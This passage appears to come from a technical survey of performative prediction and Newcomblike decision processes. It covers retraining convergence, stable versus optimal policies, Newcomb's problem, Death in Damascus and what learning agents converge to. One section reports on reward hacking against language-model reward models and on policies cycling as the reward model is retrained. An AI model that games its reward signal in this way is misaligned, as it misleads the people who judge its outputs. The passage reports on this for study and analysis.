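x(1 − ky) − x²/2,

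where k measures how strongly the others react. If the fund treats y as given, its best choice is x = 1 − ky. It makes that choice, the others come to expect it, and the fund chooses again.

With k = 0.5 and a start at x = 0, the fund buys 1, then 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625, and approaches 2/3. This point is stable because 2/3 is the best reply when the others expect 2/3, and it earns the fund 0.222. A fund that always bought 1/2 would earn 0.25, the most it can get once the others correctly expect what it will buy. But 1/2 is not stable, because when the others expect 1/2, the fund can earn 0.281 that month by buying 0.75. The higher payoff lasts only until the others adjust their expectations, and retraining then takes the fund back to 2/3.

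With k = 1.5, retraining never settles. A stable point exists at 0.4, but each round moves the fund to the opposite side of it and 1.5 times as far away. If the fund can only buy between 0 and 1, it ends up alternating between the two. It earns nothing in the months when it buys 0. Buying 1 looks attractive because the others expected 0, but once they expect 1, it is worth −1.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence. It involves three quantities:

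- ε, the sensitivity, which limits how far the data distribution can move for a given change in the model;
- β, the smoothness, which limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change;
- γ, the strong convexity, which says how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. In the fund's case, if the data are the price increase ky, then β and γ are both 1 and ε is k, so the condition is k < 1. Retraining can fail to converge if any of the three requirements is not met. For example, if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can fail to converge even when the data depend only slightly on the model.

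Perdomo and colleagues also prove that when the loss is strongly convex and does not vary too fast with the data, all stable and optimal models lie within a distance of each other proportional to ε/γ. A stable model is therefore nearly optimal when the reaction is weak, but with stronger reactions the bound can be too large to be informative. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case, with ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, in which methods for finding stable points converge to the worst possible model.

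A change to the fund's payoff produces the same result. Suppose the payoff is kxy − x²/2, with k = 0.75 and positions from −1 to 1, so that the fund gains when others expect it to go the same way. The best reply to y is 0.75y, so retraining shrinks any position towards 0, where the payoff is 0. But a position x that others correctly expect is worth x²/4, which means retraining converges to the worst position available, while the best are −1 and 1.

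### Mixing models to make them stable

The convergence condition excludes reactions that jump, which are common because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin, where public schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The likelihood of graduation changes abruptly at the cutoff.

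In a simplified version from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. With retraining, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. No prediction is stable, because each one produces an outcome that a different prediction would fit better.

A mixture of models can be stable to within as small a margin as we like, even though a single model cannot. Suppose the learner deploys a prediction just below 1/2 half the time and 1/2 the other half. The outcomes are then evenly split between 1 and 0. The best single prediction for such data is 1/2, with an average squared error of 0.25. The mixture's error is almost the same, and the difference shrinks as the lower prediction approaches 1/2.

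Farina and Perdomo show that such mixtures always exist and that standard algorithms find them. They start from algorithms with low external regret, which is how much worse the learner does than the best fixed choice would have done on the same data. If such an algorithm deploys T models in turn, a mixture that weights them equally is stable to within the regret divided by T. This is because low regret means that no single model would have done much better on the same data, which is almost the definition of a stable mixture. The rest of the proof replaces the observed data with their expected distribution. The argument holds however people respond to predictions.

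The fund can use this result at k = 1.5, where retraining on the latest month fails. If it instead chooses the best reply to the average expectation over all past months, the older data damp the swings, and its purchases run 0, 1, 0.25, 0.375, 0.39 and approach the stable point at 0.4.

Randomising also avoids a computational barrier. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1, which means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient method. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that when the original conditions on the loss and the response hold, a stable mixture can be turned into a single stable model, so aiming for a mixture loses nothing in that case.

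A stable solution is not necessarily a good one. At k = 1.5, the fund's stable purchase of 0.4 is worth 0.08, while buying 0.25 every month would be worth 0.125. External regret doesn't measure this loss because it holds the others' expectations fixed, but policy regret does because it counts how they would have reacted to a different choice.

### Performative reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy can change both where its actions lead and what they earn. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the framework to this case. Each policy π produces its own MDP, with its own transitions and rewards. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns at least as much in the MDP it produces as any other policy would earn in the MDP that other policy produces. It is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more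 in the MDP it produces.

They show with a single-state example that the two can differ. An agent chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b, where ε is a small positive number. Always choosing b is stable, because both rewards are then 1/2 and the agent has no reason to switch. But choosing a with probability 1/4 raises the average reward to 1/2 + ε/8 per step. Whenever the agent uses a, its reward is lower than b's, and using it helps only by raising the reward for b. An agent that retrained in the environment produced by this better policy would therefore give up a and lose the extra reward.

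Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy and the learner adds a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the agent concentrates on fewer states and actions. The penalty makes each new policy less sensitive to changes in the environment. For a given sensitivity, a large enough penalty guarantees convergence, but the theorem can require a very large one. For example, suppose an environment has ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, transitions that do not react and rewards with a sensitivity of only 0.001. The formula then requires a penalty weight of about 7,600, while the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1. Training with that weight would mostly minimise the penalty. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well converge with a much smaller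 penalty.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead. Ordinary retraining estimates how the reward would change if the policy changed and the environment did not. Their method estimates how the reward changes when both change, by evaluating slightly different policies in the environments those policies produce, and then adjusts the policy in the direction that increases the reward. They prove that it reaches a nearly optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps. The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly, which rules out an opponent who switches abruptly to her best response. It also requires the agent to visit every state often enough and the regulariser to be strong enough to outweigh the environment's reaction. The regulariser rewards randomness in the policy, so the method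 optimises the reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the assumption by using mixtures, as Farina and Perdomo did, but finds that their result carries over only in part. Local and global stability weigh possible improvements differently. If the deployed policy makes a poor choice in some state, local stability weighs the mistake by how often that policy visits the state, while global stability weighs it by how often the alternative policy would. Local stability therefore gives little weight to mistakes in a state the deployed policy rarely reaches, even if a much better policy would spend most of its time there.

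Mandal proves that a simple learning rule reaches local stability however abruptly the environment reacts. Global stability is harder to reach, and he constructs a chain of states, ending in either a good or a bad one, in which some mixture is perfectly stable locally but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. This happens because the transitions react. If only the rewards react, his results allow mixtures to become globally stable however sharply the rewards change. If the transitions react within a bounded range, a gap remains that grows with the range, and he proves that learning from observed trajectories cannot remove it entirely.

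These mixtures differ from the mixed policies of the previous sections because the learner in Mandal's model draws one policy at the start of each episode, and the environment reacts to that policy rather than to the probabilities of drawing it. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent would choose always rock, always paper or always scissors before each match, and the opponent would then learn which one she faces. The agent would lose every round. This mixture is also far from stable, because any fixed throw would have averaged 0 against the opponent's three replies.

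Now suppose the three policies each favour one throw only slightly, with probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%. The opponent still identifies and counters the favoured throw, but the agent loses only 0.01 per round because each policy is nearly random. The draw between policies balances the opponent's replies, so no fixed alternative would have averaged more than 0. The mixture is therefore stable to within 0.01, the most that retraining could gain per round.

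### Reward models that change during training

Language model training is one case where the developer controls the reaction. In a common form of training, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Karwowski and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Gao and co-workers in which a fixed standard stood in for human judgement. As training against the reward model continued, performance by that standard rose and then fell. The fall was gentler with larger reward models and more data.

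With a frozen reward model, Goodhart's law takes the form of reward hacking in a fixed environment. The same answer to the same question gets the same score, whichever policy produced it. But the policy moves towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model scores such answers less reliably.

A developer can respond by retraining the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's answers. The reward then becomes policy-dependent from one round to the next, because an answer's score depends on what the policy has been producing. A trick that scored high in one round may score low in the next, just as always playing rock stops working once the opponent notices. Unlike the opponent's reaction, retraining is meant to bring the reward closer to what people want.

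A policy can still cycle between behaviors when its reward model is retrained. Suppose a language model can answer in two styles, which human judges value at 1 and 0.5, and the reward model scores a style accurately if it has seen many examples of it but overrates an unfamiliar style by 1. While the policy uses the better style, the reward model gives that style 1 and the worse, unfamiliar one 1.5, so the policy switches. After retraining on the new answers alone, the reward model gives the worse style 0.5 and the better one, now unfamiliar again, 2. The policy switches back, and the cycle repeats. If the developer retrains on both the old and new comparisons, the reward model becomes accurate about both styles and the policy settles on the better one.

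Even when this process settles, the policy is only stable, meaning it is the best one for the reward model that its own answers produce. If the judges consistently overrate long answers, each new batch of comparisons contains the same bias, and retraining preserves it. Updating the reward model can correct errors caused by unfamiliar answers, but not errors that the judges share.

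## Decision processes whose rewards depend on the policy

A Newcomblike decision process, or NDP, is an MDP in which the transitions and rewards may also depend on the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and below 1. The other two parts of the MDP take the policy as an extra input:

- the transition function T(s, a, π) gives the chance of each next state when an agent with policy π takes action a in state s;
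- the reward function R(s, a, s′, π) gives the reward, possibly random but always within fixed limits, for moving from s to s′ by action a.

π is the whole policy, including what it would do in states other than the current one. T and R are also defined for actions that the policy never takes, so we can ask what scissors would earn against an opponent who expects rock every time. If T and R do not vary with π, the NDP is an ordinary MDP.

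Performative reinforcement learning uses almost the same object, which *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes as M(π). That field usually studies repeated retraining, whereas Bell and colleagues study a standard agent that learns while it acts.

### Two problems with one state

Death in Damascus comes from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Death will come for you tomorrow, and you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting your policy, and you die if you are in it. Bell and colleagues give survival a reward of 10 and death 0. If the agent stays with probability p, Death waits in Damascus with probability p. Staying then earns 10(1 − p) on average and fleeing earns 10p, so the policy is worth

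V(p) = p · 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) · 10p = 20p(1 − p).

Always staying and always fleeing are both worth 0. Choosing by a fair coin flip is worth 5 and is the only optimal policy. The split is even because the payoffs are symmetric. If meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0, the best policy is to flee two-thirds of the time, which is worth about 6.7.

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected you to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Bell and colleagues use 10 for the opaque box and 5 for the transparent one. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, so one-boxing earns 10p and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. The policy is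 worth

V(p) = p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | Policy is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing in every row, but the best policy is to always one-box. By moving from the first row to the last, the agent gives up the 5 in the transparent box but causes the opaque box to be filled with 10.

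The predictor does not have to be very accurate for one-boxing to be the better policy. Aryal and colleagues give the predictor an accuracy α, where α = 1 means it predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it and α = 0.5 means it guesses at random. Their boxes hold rewards of 10 and 1. Switching from always two-boxing to always one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 2α − 1 but gives up the reward of 1, so it increases the expected reward if 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. With the original million and thousand, the threshold is 0.5005. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, argue that such situations are therefore fairly common when the stakes are high, and mention employers who predict whether an employee will be trustworthy.

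In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and 21.3% favoured one-boxing. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, because the choice cannot affect what is already in the box. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing, because the choice is evidence of what is in the box. An NDP specifies what each policy earns, so the best policy can be calculated without settling which theory is right about a single choice.

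A correlation between actions and outcomes is not enough to justify making R depend on π. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts more likely to pet cats. People who pet a kitten are then more likely to be infected, but petting does not cause infection. If a new policy would leave the infection rate unchanged, R should not depend on π. In Newcomb's problem R should depend on π, because the predictor would have filled the box differently for an agent with a different policy.

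### Which textbook results fail

In a fixed environment, some deterministic policy is always optimal. When rewards depend on the policy, this can fail, as it does in Death in Damascus, but it still holds in Newcomb's problem. With one state and two actions, let p be the probability that the policy takes the first action. In a fixed environment, the policy's value is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1. The value is also linear in Newcomb's problem, even though the rewards for both actions change with p. In Death in Damascus, the value is a curve that peaks in the middle.

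Bellman's optimality equation also fails. In a fixed environment, it says that the optimal value of a state is

v(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ · (expected v of the next state)],

where R(s, a) is the expected reward. The values of an optimal policy satisfy this equation, and any policy whose values satisfy it in every state is optimal. Many planning methods, and Q-learning, rely on this. Neither half holds in Newcomb's problem. Always one-boxing is worth 10, but two-boxing would earn 15 under that policy, so the best policy violates the equation. Always two-boxing is worth 5, and no action earns more than 5 under it, so the worst policy satisfies the equation, and agents that learn the value of each action are drawn towards it.

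The equation works in a fixed environment because an agent that finds a better action can switch to it without changing anything else. But in Newcomb's problem, switching to two-boxing empties the opaque box. The equation can still hold at the optimum of an NDP. In Death in Damascus, for example, both actions earn 5 under the fair coin, and the coin is worth 5.

Evaluating a single policy is no harder than in an ordinary MDP, because fixing π also fixes T and R, and the usual methods then give the policy's value. Comparing policies is harder because each has to be evaluated in its own MDP. Mandal and colleagues point out that reactive transitions change even the set of feasible policies the learner optimises over, since each policy changes how often the agent can reach each state.

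Bell and colleagues observe that the best policy in an NDP depends on where the agent starts, so a third result, that one policy can be optimal from every starting state, does not carry over. A simplified Tempting Button shows why. Suppose there are two rooms and the agent stays in the one where it starts. In the first room, it earns 1 for pushing a button and −1 for not pushing it. The second room has no button, and the agent earns −1 there if its policy would push the button in the first room and 1 if it would not. An agent that starts in the first room should therefore have a policy of always pushing, and one that starts in the second should have a policy of never pushing. If the agent starts in the first room with probability x and its policy pushes with probability p, the expected reward is (2x − 1)(2p − 1), so pushing is best only if x is above one half.

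This also makes planning harder. Suppose the agent starts in the second room but may later move to the first. If it replans on arrival as though the problem began there, it will push the button, even if never pushing was the best policy from the start. Everitt and colleagues use the term "time inconsistency" for cases where an agent changes its plan even though events have gone as the plan assumed. An agent that solves an ordinary MDP correctly doesn't have this problem, because the best plan from the start is also best from every state it leads to.

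### What continuity secures

An NDP is continuous if T and R change only slightly when the policy changes slightly. Bell and colleagues show that a continuous NDP has an optimal policy for each distribution of starting states. The expected reward is then a continuous function of the policy's probabilities, and the set of possible policies is closed and bounded, so the function has a maximum.

If the rewards do not depend continuously on the policy, there may be no best policy. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box whenever the agent one-boxes more than half the time. An agent that one-boxes 51% of the time earns 10 + 0.49 × 5 = 12.45 on average, and one-boxing 50.1% of the time raises this to 12.495. At exactly 50%, the box is empty and the agent earns only 2.5 on average. The agent's average earnings can get arbitrarily close to 12.5 but never reach it.

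This predictor has to know the probability exactly. If he can only run the agent's code and count how often it one-boxes, he cannot reliably distinguish 50.1% from 49.9%. Suppose he runs it three times and fills the box if at least two runs one-box. The chance of a full box is then 3p² − 2p³, which is continuous in p. The agent does best by one-boxing about 91% of the time, which has a value of about 10.2. If the predictor uses the majority of 101 runs, the best probability is about 62%, and the value is about 11.8. A best policy exists in both cases, and its probability of one-boxing moves towards one half as the predictor takes more samples.

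Bell and colleagues give sampling as one reason to expect continuity in realistic cases. The argument does not cover someone who reads a published probability and applies a cutoff. But an NDP can have an optimum without being continuous. For example, uniform play is optimal in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays a best response, even though the rewards are discontinuous. A slight shift from favouring rock to favouring paper changes her reply from paper to scissors, and the reward for playing scissors drops from 1 to 0.

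### Whether a larger state makes the environment fixed

One objection is that NDPs add nothing new, because any of them becomes an ordinary decision process once the state contains enough information. This is true when a rock-paper-scissors opponent reacts only to past throws. It is also true of a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the predictor always expects the agent to repeat its last choice, since the state can record that choice. One-boxing gives up 5 now and adds 10 in the next round, so it is best when 10γ > 5, that is, when γ > 1/2. The optimal policy is deterministic, and Bellman's equation holds.

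But the state may have to be very large. An opponent in rock-paper-scissors could react to the entire sequence of the agent's throws, and there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences after 20 rounds. A learner that treated each sequence as a separate state would hardly ever see the same state twice. If the opponent reacts only to how often the agent has used each throw, about 500,000 states are enough to describe the first 1,000 throws. But the agent can use this shortcut only if it knows what the opponent keeps track of.

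The repeated version also differs from the original problem because its agent one-boxes to get better rewards in later rounds, and so should two-box in the last one. In the NDP, always one-boxing is the best policy even for an agent that plays once, because the predictor responds to the policy without needing a record of past choices.

Some environments react to both past behaviour and the current policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models environments that depend on the deployed policy and on the environment's previous dynamics. For example, drivers' expectations of a self-driving car might move a tenth of the way towards its actual policy each month. Including the drivers' current expectations in the state accounts for where they start from. That is enough if the drivers learn only from what the car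 does, but if they also read about its new software, their expectations still depend directly on the policy.

Adding history to the state fails when the environment uses information that the history does not contain. A newly delivered car has no driving history, but other drivers may already know how cars of that model behave. In Alexander and colleagues' proof, two agents earn different rewards although their actual behaviour is identical, so no state built from past events can distinguish them.

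Newcomb's problem also becomes an ordinary MDP if the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs and a perfect forecast, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5. An agent that one-boxes with probability p then earns 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p on average, the same as when the predictor knows only the policy. But one-boxing is now the better action, so solving Bellman's equation yields the optimal policy, which is to one-box.

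The same change alters Death in Damascus. If Death foresees the action perfectly, every policy is worth 0, including the fair coin. In Newcomb's problem, a full opaque box adds 10 whichever action the agent takes, so the prediction matters only through how often the box is full. In Death in Damascus, the payoff depends on whether the prediction matches the action, and an agent can avoid a match only if the outcome of its coin toss is hidden from Death.

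Treating the choice of policy as the action also gives a fixed environment. In Death in Damascus, the agent then chooses a number p and receives 20p(1 − p), so it should always choose one half. This works for any NDP once the starting distribution is fixed. Aryal and colleagues' implementation does this by scoring a grid of candidate policies and drawing an action from the best one.

The drawback of this search is the number of candidate policies. With two actions and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 11 policies for one state and about 26 billion for ten. In a fixed environment, the agent can avoid such a search by using Bellman's equation to choose its action in each state separately.

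### Replacing the predictor with copies

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, replace the predictor with simulated copies of the agent. In Death in Damascus, suppose Death runs one copy and goes to the city the copy chooses. The real agent survives if it chooses the other city, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The policy is again worth 20p(1 − p), but the outcome now depends only on two actions drawn from the same policy.

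The result is still not an ordinary MDP, because the agent does not know whether it is the copy or the original. If it knew, it could always survive by staying in Damascus as the copy and fleeing as the original. The theorem about deterministic policies assumes that the agent can see which state it is in, so it does not apply.

Cooper and colleagues use this uncertainty to reconsider causal decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original has a causal reason to one-box. If it is the copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the original, one-boxing costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore worth $499,500 more on average than two-boxing.

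This approach covers many NDPs but not all. Cooper and colleagues show that a finite number of copies can reproduce a reaction exactly only if the reaction's probability is a particular kind of polynomial in the agent's own probabilities, such as 3p² − 2p³ for the majority of three runs. One of their examples, √(0.8p + 0.1), is not a polynomial, but copies can approximate any continuous reaction as closely as desired. For some discontinuous reactions, no reasonable theory of what probability the agent should assign to being a copy makes causal decision theory always compatible with the best policy.

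### How an NDP differs from a Stackelberg game

In a Stackelberg game, a leader chooses a policy and a follower then plays a best response to it. For self-driving cars, Bell and colleagues suggest treating the manufacturer as the leader and human drivers as the followers. The leader in any such game faces an NDP once we specify how the follower chooses between equally good responses, because T and R can include the follower's response.

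Not every NDP is a game of this kind, because the environment need not play a best response. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, if the agent one-boxes 60% of the time, the predictor expects one-boxing 60% of the time and is right in 52% of cases. A predictor who wanted to be right as often as possible would always expect this agent to one-box, and would be right in 60%. This is the predictor with a cutoff at one half, against whom the agent had no best policy. Game theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. The predictor would then fill the box when the agent one-boxes exactly half the time, and the agent would get its 12.5.

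The two models can have the same best policy but differ in how much reward the agent loses by deviating from it. For example, staying half the time is best in both models. Staying 60% of the time is worth 4 if Death always goes to the more likely city, and 4.8 if he goes to each city as often as the agent does.

Bell and colleagues doubt that drivers play best responses, because people seldom reason rationally about unlikely but serious events such as crashes, and they rely on simplified ideas of how a car behaves. With an NDP, researchers can use whatever reaction they have measured. Without measurements, they have to get T and R some other way, such as by assuming best responses. Game theory can also predict and advise several parties at once, whereas an NDP models a single agent.

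Both can require mixed policies. According to *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), finite discounted stochastic games, which extend MDPs to several players, always have a stationary equilibrium, but the players may have to randomise in it.

### Environments that simulate the agent

Tempting Button is an example of what Alexander and colleagues call an extended environment, which receives the agent itself as an input, along with the history so far. Alexander and Pedersen (2021) explain in *Pseudo-visibility* that an NDP can query only the agent's policy at the current step, while an extended environment can query how the agent would act after any training, including training it has never had.

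Tempting Button uses only the agent's current policy, but other environments from Alexander and colleagues also depend on how the agent learns. One rewards the agent for ignoring rewards. It trains a copy of the agent on the same events with every reward set to zero, then gives the agent a reward of 1 if it acts as the copy would and −1 if not. Two agents with the same current policy can therefore receive different rewards if they learn differently from rewards. Another environment compares the agent with a copy that has half its learning rate.

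Such environments can take a lot of computation to run. The one that rewards ignoring rewards can keep a single copy of the agent and train it alongside the original. But another rewards the agent for acting as it would if its history had happened in reverse, which requires training a new copy from scratch at every step. Alexander and colleagues found practical versions of 23 of the 25 environments they originally wrote.

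A designer may want an agent to learn from this kind of reaction. Alexander and Pedersen propose training guards in a computer game to ignore certain players they can see. The training environment determines what the guard would have done if the player were invisible, and penalizes the guard for acting differently. A guard might then ignore the player until a treasure is at risk, when losing it would outweigh the penalty. Computing the penalty requires only the current policy, so this is an NDP.

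Alexander and colleagues also wrote a version of Newcomb's problem in which a copy of the agent determines what goes in the opaque box. Standard learning agents soon learned to one-box. The copy received the same training as the agent, and the experiments were set up so that identically trained copies would act identically, so the contents of the box matched the agent's actual choice, as they do with a perfect forecast of the action. One-boxing therefore earned a higher reward than two-boxing. The result does not carry over to Bell and colleagues' version, where the predictor knows only the probabilities of the agent's actions.

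Another experiment by Alexander and colleagues shows that behaviour in impossible situations can affect rewards in practice. They modified each agent to check its history for any action it would not have taken and, if it found one, to repeat its first action from then on. In a fixed environment the modification changes nothing, because no such history occurs. On 25 extended environments and versions of them with the rewards reversed, it raised the scores of all four standard learners. PPO's score rose from 0.07 to 0.33, and the other three rose by 0.02 to 0.09. The gains may depend on the choice of environments, which they describe as unsophisticated. A simple agent that takes the first action it has not yet seen punished scored 0.76, higher than any of the four, and the modification lowered its score to 0.71.

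## What reinforcement learning agents converge to in such processes

An agent that knows how its environment reacts can compare policies and pick the best one. A learning agent usually sees only its own actions and the rewards that follow. Most standard learners use these to estimate how good each action is, then favour the actions with the highest estimates. In a fixed environment, this leads to an optimal policy if the agent explores enough. In a Newcomblike decision process (NDP), the agent may instead learn the worst available policy or never settle on one.

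Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes a in s, earns r and arrives in s′, it replaces the estimate with

(1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α controls how far each new experience moves the estimate. The examples below have one state and a discount factor γ of 0, so Q(a) is a weighted average of the past rewards for action a.

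The agent also needs a rule for turning estimates into choices. Under ε-greedy, it takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and splits the remaining ε evenly among the others. Under softmax, it takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where β is the temperature. If two actions have estimates of 10 and 5, softmax takes the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 5, and 99.3% of the time at a temperature of 1. Designers usually lower ε or β towards 0 during training, so that the agent explores early and later almost always takes the action that has the highest estimate.

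A softmax agent can play any mixture of actions if their estimated values are close enough. An ε-greedy agent with a small ε always puts nearly all its probability on one action, which matters greatly when the environment reacts to the agent's action probabilities.

### Ratifiable policies

The true expected reward of action a when the agent follows policy π is q_π(a). A policy π is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest q_π of all available actions. It is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes have the same q_π, even if other actions have a higher one. With several states, the condition must hold in each one.

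Always one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is weakly ratifiable, because it involves only one action. It is not strongly ratifiable, because two-boxing would earn 5 more under that policy. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which is also the worst policy. From here on, "ratifiable" alone means strongly ratifiable.

The idea comes from ratificationism in philosophy, which holds, roughly, that a rational decision leads only to acts that still look best once the agent takes that decision into account. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act, and they use ratifiability to describe what learners do, whether or not it is rational.

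The central theorem applies to agents whose probability of taking the actions with the highest estimated value approaches 1, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges. If such an agent's policy does converge, the limit is ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often. If the limit policy took an action that earned less than some alternative, the estimates would eventually reflect the difference and the agent would stop taking the worse action, so this policy could not be the limit.

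Q-learning and its close relatives SARSA and Expected SARSA meet the accuracy condition in any continuous NDP if the agent keeps trying every action and its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. As the policy converges, the environment approaches the ordinary MDP that the limit policy produces. The usual proof that Q-learning works in an MDP then applies, with an extra error term that shrinks to zero.

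An agent that stops exploring may never learn what an abandoned action would earn. The policy it converges to only has to be weakly ratifiable. This excludes very little, since every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable. An agent that stopped two-boxing early could therefore one-box forever.

Bell and colleagues also prove that every continuous NDP has a ratifiable policy. Their proof maps each policy π to the set of policies that are optimal when the environment π produces is held fixed. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used in the standard proof that games have equilibria, implies that some policy belongs to its own set. That policy is optimal in the environment it produces, so it is both ratifiable and performatively stable.

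A ratifiable policy may not exist if the rewards don't change continuously with the policy. Suppose Death goes to Damascus if the agent stays there at least half the time, and to Aleppo otherwise. If the agent stays at least half the time, fleeing to Aleppo earns 10 and staying earns 0, so a ratifiable policy would never stay. If it stays less than half the time, staying earns 10 and fleeing earns 0, so a ratifiable policy would always stay. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no policy is ratifiable.

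Where ratifiable policies exist, some can be much worse than others. In the Coordination Game, two players each choose a or b. Both earn 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Suppose the opponent draws from the agent's own policy, which chooses a with probability p. Then a earns 2p on average and b earns 1 − p. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable, and earn 2 and 1 respectively. Choosing a one-third of the time is also ratifiable, but it earns only 2/3 on average, less than any other policy. A learner is unlikely to stay there, because a slight shift towards either action makes that action the better one. But a learner that begins by mostly choosing b can easily settle on always choosing b, which earns half as much as always choosing a.

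An optimal policy may fail even the weak test. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where p is the probability of taking the first. The second action earns −100(p − 1/2)², and the first always earns 1 more. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and is worth about 0.5. But because the first action always earns more than the second, a learner that keeps exploring can converge only to taking the first every time, which is worth −24.

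Ratifiability works better in zero-sum games. If the opponent knows the agent's policy and plays a best response to it, only a maximin policy can be ratifiable. Bell and colleagues report that some value-based learners find the uniform mixture in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against such an opponent.

### Agents that never settle

An agent may be unable to hold a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is a fair coin flip. An ε-greedy agent with a small ε never has a policy close to that, so it cannot converge if it keeps exploring. It stays in Damascus until its estimates favour Aleppo, then flees until they favour Damascus again. With ε at 0.01, its policy is worth 0.2 each day, against 5 for the coin flip. Spending half its days in each city over the long run does not help, because Death responds to each day's policy.

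Softmax agents can do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on the asymmetric version of the problem, in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5. Fleeing two-thirds of the time is then the optimal policy and the only ratifiable one. The asymmetry makes the result easier to interpret, because any softmax agent mixes about evenly while its temperature is high, so an even mixture in the symmetric version would not be evidence of learning.

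In the experiments, the temperature at step n was n to the power −c, so a larger c meant faster cooling. There were 20,000 runs for each c that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 runs for each of a finer set of values between 0.5 and 0.55. A run counted as successful if its estimate for fleeing was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. This threshold lies between what fleeing earns under the optimal policy, about 6.7, and what it earns if the agent always flees, which is 5.

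The agents reliably reached the optimal policy when the temperature fell slowly enough. When it falls too fast, an agent can presumably get stuck always fleeing, because it no longer tries Damascus often enough to discover that staying would now earn 10. The success rate also reliably showed a kink at c = 0.5, which the paper does not explain.

The mixture depends on a small difference between the agent's estimates. At c = 0.3, the temperature after 5,000 steps is about 0.08, so the agent flees two-thirds of the time only if its estimate for fleeing is about 0.05 higher than its estimate for staying. In this problem, the environment corrects deviations from the mixture. If the agent flees too often, fleeing earns less than staying, so its estimates shift in favor of staying and it flees less often.

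In other problems, the environment amplifies deviations. Bell and colleagues constructed one with three actions and called it the Repellor Problem. The expected reward of action i is

π(i + 1) + 4 · 13³ · π(i) · (π(1) − 1/4)(π(2) − 1/4)(π(3) − 1/4),

where the action after the third is the first, and the second term counts only while all three probabilities are at least 1/4. Near the uniform mixture, that term is worth about five times the action's own probability. If the agent takes the first action 34% of the time and the others 33% each, the first earns 2.05 and the others 2.00 and 2.01. The agent therefore takes the first action even more often. Once some probability falls below 1/4, the bonus disappears and only the first term remains. An agent that mostly takes action 1 then finds that action 3 earns more, and after that action 2, and then action 1 again.

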